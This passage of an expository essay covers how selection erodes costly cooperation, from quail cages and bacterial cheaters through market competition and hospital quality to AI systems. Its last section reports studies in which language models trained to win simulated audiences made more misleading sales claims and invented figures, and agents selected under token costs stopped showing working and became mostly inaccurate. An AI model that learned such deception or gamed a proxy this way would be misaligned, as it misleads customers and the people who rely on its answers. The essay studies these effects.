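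An experiment on quail made a fairer comparison. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, selected two lines for weight at 43 days by the same statistical method, with 16 birds to a cage. In one line, cage-mates were at least half-siblings, and in the other they came from different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed cages.

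Their genetic estimates help explain the difference. The variance in a bird's own growth was 24.6, and its covariance with the bird's effect on each cage-mate was −1.2. So when selection raises a bird's own growth by 24.6 units, it lowers the growth of each of its 15 cage-mates by 1.2 units. The total loss of 18 units cancels nearly three-quarters of the gain. In a family cage, a bird whose genes hold back its neighbours lives among relatives with some of the same genes, who hold it back in turn. Breeding from the heaviest birds therefore also favours birds that hold their neighbours back less. A simple calculation from the same estimates predicts about eight times as much progress in family cages as in mixed ones, close to the tenfold difference observed.

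### Bacteria that stop cooperating

When *Myxococcus xanthus*, the bacterium in the 12 populations above, runs out of food, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells, as Schaal, Manhes and Velicer describe in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*. Biologists call a mutant a *cheater* if it makes few spores by itself but more than its share when mixed with cooperating cells.

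The advantage of cheating can be very large. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* reports an experiment in which one cheater strain made up 1 per cent of the cells at the start of starvation and about 25 per cent of the spores at the end. A strain with a growth advantage of 0.1 per cent a generation would take about 3,500 generations to increase its share by the same amount.

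If the cheater kept that advantage in every round of starvation, its share would go from 1 per cent to 25, then 92, then 99.7. If spore production were proportional to the number of cooperators, it would fall to 75 per cent of normal in the second round, 8 per cent in the third and 0.3 per cent in the fourth. The cheaters' advantage over their neighbours would therefore reduce the output of the whole population.

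Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put mixtures of cheating and cooperating bacteria through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted. Others spread and then caused their own extinction, and in some mixtures the whole population died out. Selection within a population can therefore destroy it, but these cultures don't show how often this happens in soil, where cells can arrive from elsewhere and cooperators have longer to evolve defences.

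### Evolutionary suicide

*Evolutionary suicide* (2005) defines the term as adaptation that leaves a previously viable population unable to survive. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Matsuda and Abrams, who showed that evolution could drive a prey species extinct.

In one of Parvinen and Dieckmann's models, a consumer eats a single food species that can't sustain itself below a certain density. At any given density of food, a consumer that harvests more intensively than its neighbours has more offspring, so selection always increases harvesting. With one set of parameter values, the two species can live together at a harvesting intensity of 3, but above about 4.28 no stable balance exists and both die out. Selection doesn't slow as harvesting nears this limit, because each consumer still gains by eating more than its neighbours just before the collapse.

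The resemblance to overfishing suggests that evolutionary suicide requires a conflict between individual and common interests. Parvinen and Dieckmann show that it can happen without one. In a second model, a population of size x this year has size

s x² e^(−x)

next year, where s is an inherited growth rate. Reproduction is poor in sparse populations, perhaps because mates are hard to find, and in crowded ones. A type with a 1 per cent higher s always leaves 1 per cent more offspring than its neighbours, however common it is. This is the constant advantage of the opening arithmetic, and it makes s rise steadily.

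When s is 10, a population of 2 grows to 5.4 and then falls to 1.3, well above the 0.11 it needs to recover. When s is 20, a population of 2 grows to 10.8 and then falls to 0.047, just below the 0.053 it needs, and dies out. The population dies out when s is above about 19.6. A slower-growing type would have survived, but the faster types have already displaced it.

The two models also differ in how much warning precedes collapse. In the harvesting model, the population shrinks gradually first. In the second, population numbers swing more and more violently, which an observer who tracked only the average might miss.

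There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists traits that may benefit individuals while making their species more likely to go extinct, including large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. But raising the risk of extinction is a much weaker effect than making it inevitable. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models but that few empirical researchers have studied it. Fossils can't show how common it is because, as Parvinen and Dieckmann point out, a species that evolved its way to extinction is hard to distinguish from one that died out for another reason. Living species are a biased sample because they are the ones that avoided it.

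Parvinen and Dieckmann also list several things that can prevent it. Harvesting more may reduce an individual's survival or reproduction, so that selection stops increasing harvesting before the threshold. Other traits may evolve in response, as when females evolve resistance to harassment by males. If offspring stay close to home, neighbours are likely to be relatives, and selection can favour restraint.

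### How costly cooperation persists

Some insects give up having offspring to help their queen raise hers, and some animals put themselves in danger by giving alarm calls. By simple growth arithmetic, both behaviours should have disappeared long ago.

Kin selection, a theory developed by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, explains much of this. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

rb > c,

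where c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to the animals it helps, and r measures how closely they are related. For half-siblings r is a quarter, so a cost of 0.1 offspring is worth paying if it gives half-siblings more than 0.4 extra offspring in total. Because relatives may carry copies of the gene for helping, part of the benefit returns to the gene even if the helper itself has no offspring.

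Helping can also spread among strangers who return it. If helping another animal lowers the helper's fitness by c, and the other later returns a benefit of b with probability w, selection favours helping whenever wb > c. If the benefit is three times the loss, the chance of return has to be above one in three. This kind of reciprocity requires repeated meetings and some way to withhold help from those who don't return it.

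*Policing* reduces the benefit of cheating. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes laboratory experiments in which a cooperating strain of *Myxococcus*, after long exposure to cheaters, evolved to suppress them, probably by releasing an inhibitor. In another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cooperators produce cyanide, and the cheaters lack the enzyme to break it down. Defences can also arise without a history of exploitation. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that cooperators could resist a cheater even though they had evolved apart from its ancestors.

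The runaway spread in the calculation above is only one possible outcome. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, found that their cheater could exploit cooperators only if the mixture contained enough cooperators. Schaal and colleagues found that cheaters usually gained less, or nothing, if the bacteria had grown with plenty of food beforehand. In nature, fruiting bodies often contain both cheaters and cooperators, according to *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution*.

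### Selection between groups

Cooperation can also spread because groups with more helpers grow faster. For example, one group of 100 animals might have 80 helpers, and another group of 100 might have 20. Each animal leaves one offspring plus the fraction of helpers in its group, minus 0.1 if it helps.

| | Helpers before | Helpers after |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 79.1% |
| Second group | 20% | 18.6% |
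| Both groups together | 50% | 54.5% |

The share of helpers falls in each group but rises overall, because the first group has 172 offspring and the second only 118. If the animals had mixed before breeding, so that half of each group helped, the overall share would have fallen from 50 to 48.3 per cent. The loss to the helper and the benefit to others are the same in both cases, but without mixing, most of the benefit goes to other helpers.

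Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average helper lives in a group where 68 per cent of animals help, and the average non-helper in one where 32 per cent do. The difference, 0.36, serves as r, so helping spreads as long as the helper loses less than 0.36 offspring by it. This is one reason biologists disagree about whether kin selection and group selection are different processes. Muir and Craig (1998), in *Improving animal well-being through genetic selection*, even describe the method that produced the gentler hens as kin selection.

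Biologists also disagree substantively about how often selection between groups matters in nature. If the two groups never exchange members or form new groups, non-helpers will eventually outcompete helpers in both. In the quail paper, Muir and colleagues say that group selection works best when groups are small and closely related, rarely exchange members and die out completely when they fail. Most biologists think these conditions are rare. *The Meaning of Death* argues that competition between individuals usually destroys the common good that cooperation produces.

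Experiments show that selection between groups is powerful when an experimenter imposes it. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes work on flour beetles in which selecting whole groups raised or lowered population size, even though the groups were random, while selecting individuals had no effect. But an experimenter who discards every failed group creates conditions that may be rare in nature, so the beetle and hen experiments do not show how often selection between groups happens without a breeder.

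### Moral feeling as a product of selection

Humans are evidence against the claim that selection leaves only what serves survival. Natural selection favoured only traits that led to more descendants, yet people care about fairness, friendship and beauty for their own sake. Kin selection could explain much of the love people feel for their children, and reciprocity and policing could explain gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats. These explanations are plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the societies in which the feelings evolved.

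Feelings that evolved because they helped people reproduce can also motivate behaviour that does not. People adopt children who aren't related to them, give money to strangers they will never meet, and use contraception. An animal that acted only to maximise its number of descendants would do few of these things. People seem to have evolved motives that led to descendants in past conditions, and those motives still operate now that conditions have changed.

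The growth arithmetic limits how reassuring this is. Our species has existed for about 10,000 generations, long enough for a net reproductive disadvantage of 0.1 per cent per generation to nearly eliminate a trait. If people have differed genetically in their capacity for moral feeling throughout that time, its survival suggests that the disadvantage was smaller, that the capacity had benefits that offset it, or that it came with other traits that did. None of these would protect the capacity if circumstances made it a large disadvantage. At a new disadvantage of 0.1 per cent per generation, though, a lineage that began as half the population would still make up 27 per cent of it after 25,000 years, so people would have a long time to respond.

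### Who pays, and who benefits

In the quail experiment, the experimenters selected both lines for the same trait in the same way and changed only which birds shared a cage. Selection made almost no progress when the birds lived with strangers, who suffered any harm they did. When relatives suffered that harm instead, the birds grew heavier and fewer of them died. A trait that disadvantages its carrier tends to last when enough of its benefit goes to others who carry it, and a harmful trait tends to spread when the harm falls on others.

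Selection between groups therefore helps only with harm done within a group. Spore production in *Myxococcus* depends on cooperation within a strain, but Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, found little cooperation between strains. They paired nine strains from distant places in every combination. In most pairings, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. In most, the harm was mutual and reduced the total number of spores, sometimes to zero.

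Selection between groups also needs more than one group. If ten isolated populations each evolve towards a threshold like the one in the harvesting model, those that stop short can resettle the places where others died out. If a species has only one population and it dies out, no others are left to resettle its habitat.

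## Does market competition remove what customers do not pay for?

Some firms close, others grow, and managers copy the ones that do well. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that although firms have no offspring, this is enough for selection to shape an economy, whatever the people in it intend. Firms survive if they make a profit, whether their owners planned well, guessed or got lucky.

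Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, though none of them knew about the petrol. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no driver had changed route.

Profit is therefore a proxy, like fitness. It includes what customers pay for and leaves out much else that people value, such as clean air or the safety of workers in another country. If protecting one of these raises costs, competition might remove it, much as selection nearly eliminated the playful lineage.

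But Alchian's test for survival is less strict than that comparison suggests. A firm needs only positive profits, not the highest possible ones. If it can make an item for £5 less than its rivals, it can spend £4 of that on safety that no customer pays for and still survive. The test is also relative, so a whole industry can spend money on such safety as long as nobody undercuts it.

Luck slows selection further. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and after a thousand years, if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen. A firm's long survival is therefore poor evidence that its practices are profitable, and a firm whose ethical practices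 cost it money could last a long time by chance.

Later work also qualifies the idea that markets select for whatever is most profitable. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) stresses Alchian's view that firms cannot really maximise profit and that markets "adopt" the ones that fit best, which can only mean the best of the firms that exist. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models practices that raise profits while causing harm, such as misselling and money laundering. In this model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. The first condition resembles the case of an animal with its own food supply.

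### Paying for what can be measured

Competition also affects how people inside the surviving firms spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder at them, but may draw attention away from the others.

Suppose a builder divides the day between speed, which the client can measure, and care, which the client can't. On a fixed wage, the builder is happy to spend 4 hours on each. The job's value is √(care × speed), which is 4, and it would be zero if either got no time at all. Write x and y for the change in hours of care and speed from this starting point. The strain on the builder is

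½x² + ½y² + cxy,

in the same units as pay, where c measures how much extra work on one task makes the other more tiring. The client now offers a bonus of 1 for each hour spent on speed.

| Interaction between the tasks | Hours of care | Hours of speed | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| c = −0.5 (each makes the other easier) | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4.99 |
| c = 0 (independent) | 4 | 5 | 4.47 |
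| c = 0.5 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 4.22 |
| c = 0.8 | 1.78 | 6.78 | 3.47 |
| c = 1 (only total hours matter) | 0 | 9 | 0 |

In the last row, the builder works an hour longer than before and produces nothing of value. A bonus of 0.01 would have done the same damage, because with any reward for speed, the builder gains more from time spent on speed than on care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in this case the best contract of the kind they consider has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

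The table also shows that the bonus does more good than harm when the tasks compete only moderately for the builder's effort. The job loses half its value only when c reaches about 0.87, and care disappears at about 0.88. A near-total loss therefore requires that the tasks draw on almost exactly the same effort and that the job be worthless without the unmeasured task. If value were the sum of the hours, the bonus in the last row would raise it from 8 to 9.

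Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain objections to paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers might stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills in the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

An employer can avoid the problem by keeping incentives weak. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees, who own their restaurants, pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest. But a firm in a competitive market has no fixed wage. Like the builder with the bonus, it earns income that depends on what buyers can see and compare. The problem is smaller if buyers can check quality as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest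 this is why contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion, while contracts for remodelling a home rarely do.

### When a rival cuts corners

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. His examples are child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulation of company earnings and commercial activities by universities.

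Shleifer's mechanism works through the owner's income. Suppose a factory owner is willing to give up some profit to avoid employing children. A rival employs them, which cuts its costs and lets it lower its price. The first owner has to match that price and so earns less. He assumes that ethical conduct is a *normal good*, which people buy less of when their income falls. The owner may therefore start employing children too, or may go out of business.

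Corruption shows that whether competition spreads a practice depends on how the practice affects costs. If an importer bribes a customs officer to charge a lower tariff, the bribe reduces the importer's costs and puts competitors who pay the full tariff at a disadvantage. If the officer demands a bribe for a permit the importer was already entitled to, the bribe raises the importer's costs, so competition between firms does not spread it in the same way. But when officials have to buy their jobs, competition for the jobs spreads both kinds of bribery, because honest candidates cannot afford the price.

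Shleifer is optimistic about how markets affect ethical conduct in the long run. Competition also makes societies richer, and richer people pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through governments that enforce rules. He thinks growth also tends to replace tribal moral beliefs with more inclusive ones. But his optimism is about whole societies over generations, and a factory owner could still give in to competitive pressure next year.

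### Why fiercer competition can leave ethics unchanged

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) reach a different result in *The Morality of Markets*. In their model, the strength of competition does not affect how ethically suppliers behave, provided three conditions hold. First, suppliers can adjust their prices freely. Second, they are *consequentialist*, meaning they care about the harm from their product in proportion to how much they sell. Third, the cost of behaving better also rises in proportion to sales.

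A shoemaker's ordinary costs are £20 a pair. A cleaner process costs another £2, customers don't care which process she uses, and she would give up £3 of profit per pair to avoid the pollution. She chooses the clean process because £3 is more than £2, however many pairs she sells. If her rivals feel as she does, they all pay the extra £2. Fierce competition then brings the price down to slightly above £22, but not to £20.

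The result is more surprising when customers prefer the unethical option. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients, some of whom want sick notes they don't need. The average patient dislikes strictness as much as a 50p price rise. Under weak competition, the doctor earns £50 per patient and loses 20 patients for every £1 rise in price. Under fierce competition, the doctor loses 200 patients for every £1 rise, but has already cut the price so far that each patient brings in only £5.

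| | Weak competition | Fierce competition | Fierce competition, price fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per patient | £50 | £5 | £50 |
| Patients lost by being strict | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit lost by being strict | £500 | £500 | £5,000 |
| Loss per original patient | 50p | 50p | £5 |

Under fierce competition, strictness drives away ten times as many patients, but the doctor makes a tenth as much profit on each. These effects cancel exactly because, once a doctor has set the most profitable price, a small change that patients dislike by a given amount loses the same profit however fierce the competition. A doctor willing to give up £1 per patient to stay honest stays honest in both of the first two columns.

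Dewatripont and Tirole get the same result whether suppliers care about total harm in the market or only about their own share of it. This also addresses the common excuse that "someone else will" do the harm if an honest supplier refuses.

Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer mainly about whether the £3 a pair that the shoemaker would give up to avoid polluting depends on her income. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the weight she puts on pollution relative to profit never changes. In Shleifer's, she would give up less as she became poorer. If competition cut her income until she was willing to give up only £1 a pair, she would switch to the dirty process. Shleifer's assumption seems more realistic for an owner close to poverty, while Dewatripont and Tirole's seems more realistic for a large company with many shareholders, because each shareholder loses little when one firm's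 profits fall.

People who follow moral rules instead of weighing consequences can also behave differently. Suppose an owner would give up as much as £3,000 a year to avoid doing wrong, however much the firm sells. If the clean process adds £2 to the cost of each pair, the owner will use it when making 1,000 pairs, for £2,000, but not when making 2,000, for £4,000. Competition would then weaken ethical conduct if it made each firm larger, but strengthen it if new firms divided a fixed market into smaller shares.

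### The most ethical suppliers

If the shoemaker's rivals don't share her concern, they use the dirty process, and competition brings the price down to £20.50. She then loses £1.50 on each pair if she keeps to the clean process. She values the cleaner air at £3, so by her own standards the loss is worth accepting, but she can't go on losing money forever.

She can no longer afford to lower her price enough to compete. Non-profits face the same limit because they have no profit to give up. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers prefer unethical behaviour, every supplier moves towards the standard of the least ethical for-profit firm as competition intensifies. If just one such firm enters a fiercely competitive market of only non-profits, everyone's standards fall.

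This makes the irrelevance result less reassuring. It shows that ethics shared by all suppliers can survive competition, but not that the higher standards of an unusual few can. A selfish entrant matters only if it can expand to serve the other suppliers' customers, which is possible in many markets.

Workers, investors and customers can still keep standards up. If skilled workers accept £2 less per pair to work for a clean shoemaker, her costs are no higher than her rivals'. Such preferences affect what firms do even under the most intense competition.

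Evidence from health care fits parts of this account. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Arnould and colleagues, which found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones placed more weight on financial results when paying and replacing managers. They also cite Gupta and colleagues (2021), who estimated that private-equity ownership of American nursing homes raised short-term deaths among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, by 10 per cent, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years. The nursing-home study measures the effect of a change of owner, so it is evidence about stronger profit incentives rather than competition itself.

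### Fixed prices and English hospitals

In the last column of the doctor's table, a regulator fixes the price. The doctor can't respond to competition by charging less, so each patient still brings in £50, and strictness now costs £5 per patient. A doctor who would give up only £1 to stay strict starts handing out sick notes. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that, at fixed prices, each doctor has more reason to be lax when the others are. Laxity can therefore spread, and two otherwise identical markets might settle on different standards.

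The same pressure helps when customers want what is good. If patients chose surgeons by their safety record and the price were fixed, disappointing a patient would cost a surgeon ten times as much in the fierce market as in the weak one. Fixing the price therefore strengthens competition on everything else customers notice, including both safety and the willingness to write false sick notes.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition with both kinds of price. From 1991, hospitals competed for contracts with local public purchasers, who bargained over price and had little information about quality. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999, measuring quality by the death rate from heart attacks and counting each hospital's rivals within 30 minutes' drive. Governments promoted competition until 1995, played it down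 in 1996 and 1997 and then discouraged it, so the study could test whether having many rivals nearby affected death rates more while competition was in favour.

Where hospitals faced more competition, waiting times were shorter but more patients died of heart attacks. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals in competitive areas cut the quality that nobody was measuring. The hospitals gave up that quality for speed, much as selection for one trait can change another trait correlated with it.

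According to Hospital Healthcare Europe, a trade publication, the decline more than cancelled a 7 per cent gain from better technology. To illustrate a loss of roughly this size, suppose 20 in every 100 heart-attack patients would have died without competition, and competition raised deaths by 10 per cent. Then 22 would die, and 78 would survive instead of 80. This would be a terrible result for a health service, but the number of survivors would still be over 97 per cent of what it would have been. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004), an earlier study covering 1995 to 1998, also linked competition to higher mortality and found a small effect.

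In 2006 the government brought competition back in a different form. It set prices centrally, gave patients a choice of five hospitals and published information about quality and waiting times. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, working paper 2010, journal version 2013) compared hospitals where competition was feasible with hospitals that had few rivals, before and after the reform. This time, deaths fell in the more competitive areas. Patients also went home sooner, and treatment cost no more.

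Carol Propper worked on both studies, and their results differ as one would expect if hospitals competed on price in the first period and on quality in the second. But the reform changed information and patient choice as well as prices, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fixing prices. Heart-attack patients also rarely choose their hospital, so using their death rate as the measure of quality assumes that competition for planned operations improves emergency care too. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the English evidence and question whether it supported the government's later plans to extend the hospital market.

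A fixed price also has to be high enough, because a hospital that loses money on every patient has no reason to attract more of them. In California, Gowrisankaran and Town found that competition for Medicare patients, whose treatment had a fixed price, increased deaths. They suggested that the price was too low.

The 1990s result does not fit well with the irrelevance theorem, because prices were negotiable and deaths still rose. One possible explanation is that NHS hospitals were public bodies that had to cover their costs. They could not trade profit for quality as freely as the shoemaker could, so they were closer to the theorem's exception for non-profits. Another is that their managers cared more about the measured targets. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

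### Drivers who want to pass

In vehicle emissions testing, prices are fixed or restricted, and a driver with a dirty car wants it to pass. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), whose work circulated earlier as *Competition and Illicit Quality*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

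A high pass rate alone could mean that the cars were cleaner. The departing customers make leniency a better explanation, because they give a garage with rivals nearby a reason to avoid failing anyone. The study still compares garages in different places, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. It also found that new garages used leniency to enter the market, at least where rules restricted prices. The doctor's table predicts this, since a new garage that cannot lower its prices can still attract customers by passing their cars.

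Hospitals after 2006 and these garages faced similar restrictions on price. Stronger competition made the hospitals safer because patients want to survive, but it made the garages more lenient because drivers want a certificate.

### Experiments on moral behaviour

Laboratory studies can vary competition directly. In experiments by Bartling and colleagues (2015), which Dewatripont and Tirole cite, sellers set a price and chose whether to make a clean product or one that was cheaper to make but harmed outsiders. More competition did not reduce sellers' concern for the outsiders, which is what the irrelevance result predicts when prices are flexible.

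Falk and colleagues (2020) tested the excuse "if I don't, someone else will" by letting people give up €10 to save a laboratory mouse. When one person alone decided, many gave up the money. When the mouse survived only if all eight people in a group gave up the money, many more people kept it. The participants resembled suppliers with fixed prices, whose only choice is whether to behave well, although the experiment was not a market.

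The result of a single experiment of this kind can depend heavily on its design. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) therefore invited independent research teams to submit their own designs. They ran 45 of the 95 submitted designs, chosen at random, with 18,123 online participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by under a tenth of a standard deviation. For comparison, men and women differ in average height by well over one standard deviation.

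The true effects varied between designs by about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single design. With about 400 people per design, that is roughly 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect, so competition would probably improve behaviour in a sizeable minority of the designs. Short online tasks also leave out selection, since nobody goes bankrupt and nobody copies the winner over several years. The study provides good evidence that competing does not quickly corrupt most people, but little evidence about which firms survive.

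### What limits the losses

In these studies, competition did only partial harm. Hospitals in competitive areas still saved most heart-attack patients, and the average participant in the experiments behaved almost as well with competition as without it. The studies compare more competition with less, so they don't show how much a market loses compared with the best possible arrangement. But none of them shows an unmeasured task disappearing, as it does in the last row of the builder's table.

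Reputation helps when customers want an attribute and can eventually find out who provides it. A builder known for careful work can charge more for it. But drivers with dirty cars prefer a garage known for lenient emissions tests. Shleifer adds that public pressure works best on firms with high profits, such as Nike, which can charge extra for its name. An unknown subcontractor that refuses to hire children may go bankrupt before shoppers start to care.

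Regulation can protect the careful shoemaker by making every rival pay the extra £2, just as a minimum spend on heating kept a household from freezing under a faulty score. Shleifer expects regulation to fail where the state is too weak to enforce it, because every firm gains by breaking the rule. Emissions testing was regulation too, but drivers chose which garage enforced it. A government could assign drivers to garages at random, so that a garage gained nothing by passing a dirty car.

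Dewatripont and Tirole argue that where ethical problems are hard to regulate away, governments should look at how firms are run and what they disclose rather than weaken competition. They also suggest shielding non-profits from intense competition with for-profit firms. The hospital results support their caution about weakening competition in general, since competition after 2006 appears to have saved lives.

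All these estimates cover only what somebody recorded. Purchasers in the 1990s gave little attention to heart-attack deaths, but hospitals counted them, and researchers later used those counts to discover the harm. Nobody kept a similar count of how often nurses had time to sit with frightened patients, so a hospital could have eliminated that time without looking worse in the data.

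## What happens when AI systems compete and the winners are copied?

A company can run a thousand copies of an AI salesperson, drop the versions that sell least and build the next version from the one that sells most. Human salespeople can't be copied, so selection among AI systems can work much faster than selection among firms. Two experiments measured how this selection affects qualities that don't help a system win. One found small increases in deception, and in the other a population of AI agents became almost useless.

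### Training on what wins an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, the model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a pitch for it. In the other two, it wrote a campaign speech from a congressional candidate's biography and a social-media post about a news article. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

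For every training item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and picked one. The first training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, trains the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. The second method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

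El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the originals. GPT-4o checked the test messages for problems such as deceptive sales claims or numbers that did not appear in the source. The table gives the results for models trained with text feedback, which on average won slightly more contests than those trained with the other method.

| Model and task | Contests won against the original | Problem | Before training | After training |
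|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Unsupported numbers | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Unsupported numbers | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Unsupported numbers | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Unsupported numbers | 7.8% | 5.5% |

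The share of campaign speeches that used populist language also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. More social-media posts encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour, though still fewer than 2 per cent. In the one exception, Llama's social-media posts contained fewer unsupported numbers after training.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than this. For sales, it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. But the gain comes from the Llama model trained by rejection fine-tuning, whose misleading claims rose by only 5.7 per cent, while the 14 per cent rise comes from the text-feedback model. The election figures similarly combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harm. The largest figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, does come from the same model as the gain it is paired with, and amounts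 to a rise from 17 posts in 1,000 to 48.

Deception also explains less than half of Llama's success in sales. Only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches were misleading. Even if each of those won every customer and an honest version would have won none, they would account for only 2.6 of the 5.9 points by which the model beat an even split. A seller could therefore discard the misleading pitches and keep more than half of the advantage. Whether sellers would do so depends on the risk of a fine or a bad reputation.

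GPT-4o's judgements were reasonably reliable, as people who checked 100 of them agreed with 88. But the tests are crude. One post said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. That is a real error, but the test would also count a correct figure as an error if the model remembered it from elsewhere.

The simulated customers seem to have been fairly realistic as readers of sales pitches. El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, almost the same as in the simulation. However, none of these people bought anything. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, and a real customer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review.

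The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the personal biographies with a list of each person's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models again learned to win more contests. Misleading sales claims still rose by 18 per cent on average, and populism by 19 per cent. But unsupported numbers in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

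During training, the two versions that compete for the audience both come from the same model. The experiment is therefore closely related to the earlier ones in which a model over-optimised a proxy without rivals. Here the proxy is audience approval. Competition is why a company would train its model this way, but El and Zou do not test whether having a rival makes the harm greater.

### Selection among agents that don't know the rules

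*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) left the model unchanged and selected among system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

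Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it was fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A new agent took its place, with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

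Nobody told the agents about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy. They had no memory and never learned whether an answer was right. The model that reworded the prompts didn't know the rules either, so nothing in the experiment could plan to exploit them.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no money, in which they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. They ran each condition ten times.

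| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The model is much more likely to get these sums right if it writes out its working, so a prompt that discourages working saves tokens but reduces accuracy. The collapse is therefore a correlated response, as in animal breeding, where selecting for one trait also changes another. Late prompts in the token market included "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

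In the neutral condition, accuracy rose without any selection, perhaps because a model that rewords a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. There were only ten runs, so this rise could be due to chance. If it is real, it could account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines. It would also mean that in the token market, selection had to overcome a drift towards greater accuracy.

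If customers value only accuracy, the token market ended with about 11 per cent of what the other market achieved, a catastrophic loss by the definition used here. The loss is this large because the buyer pays the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, which few buyers would do if they could check. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the problem in work that people cannot or do not verify.

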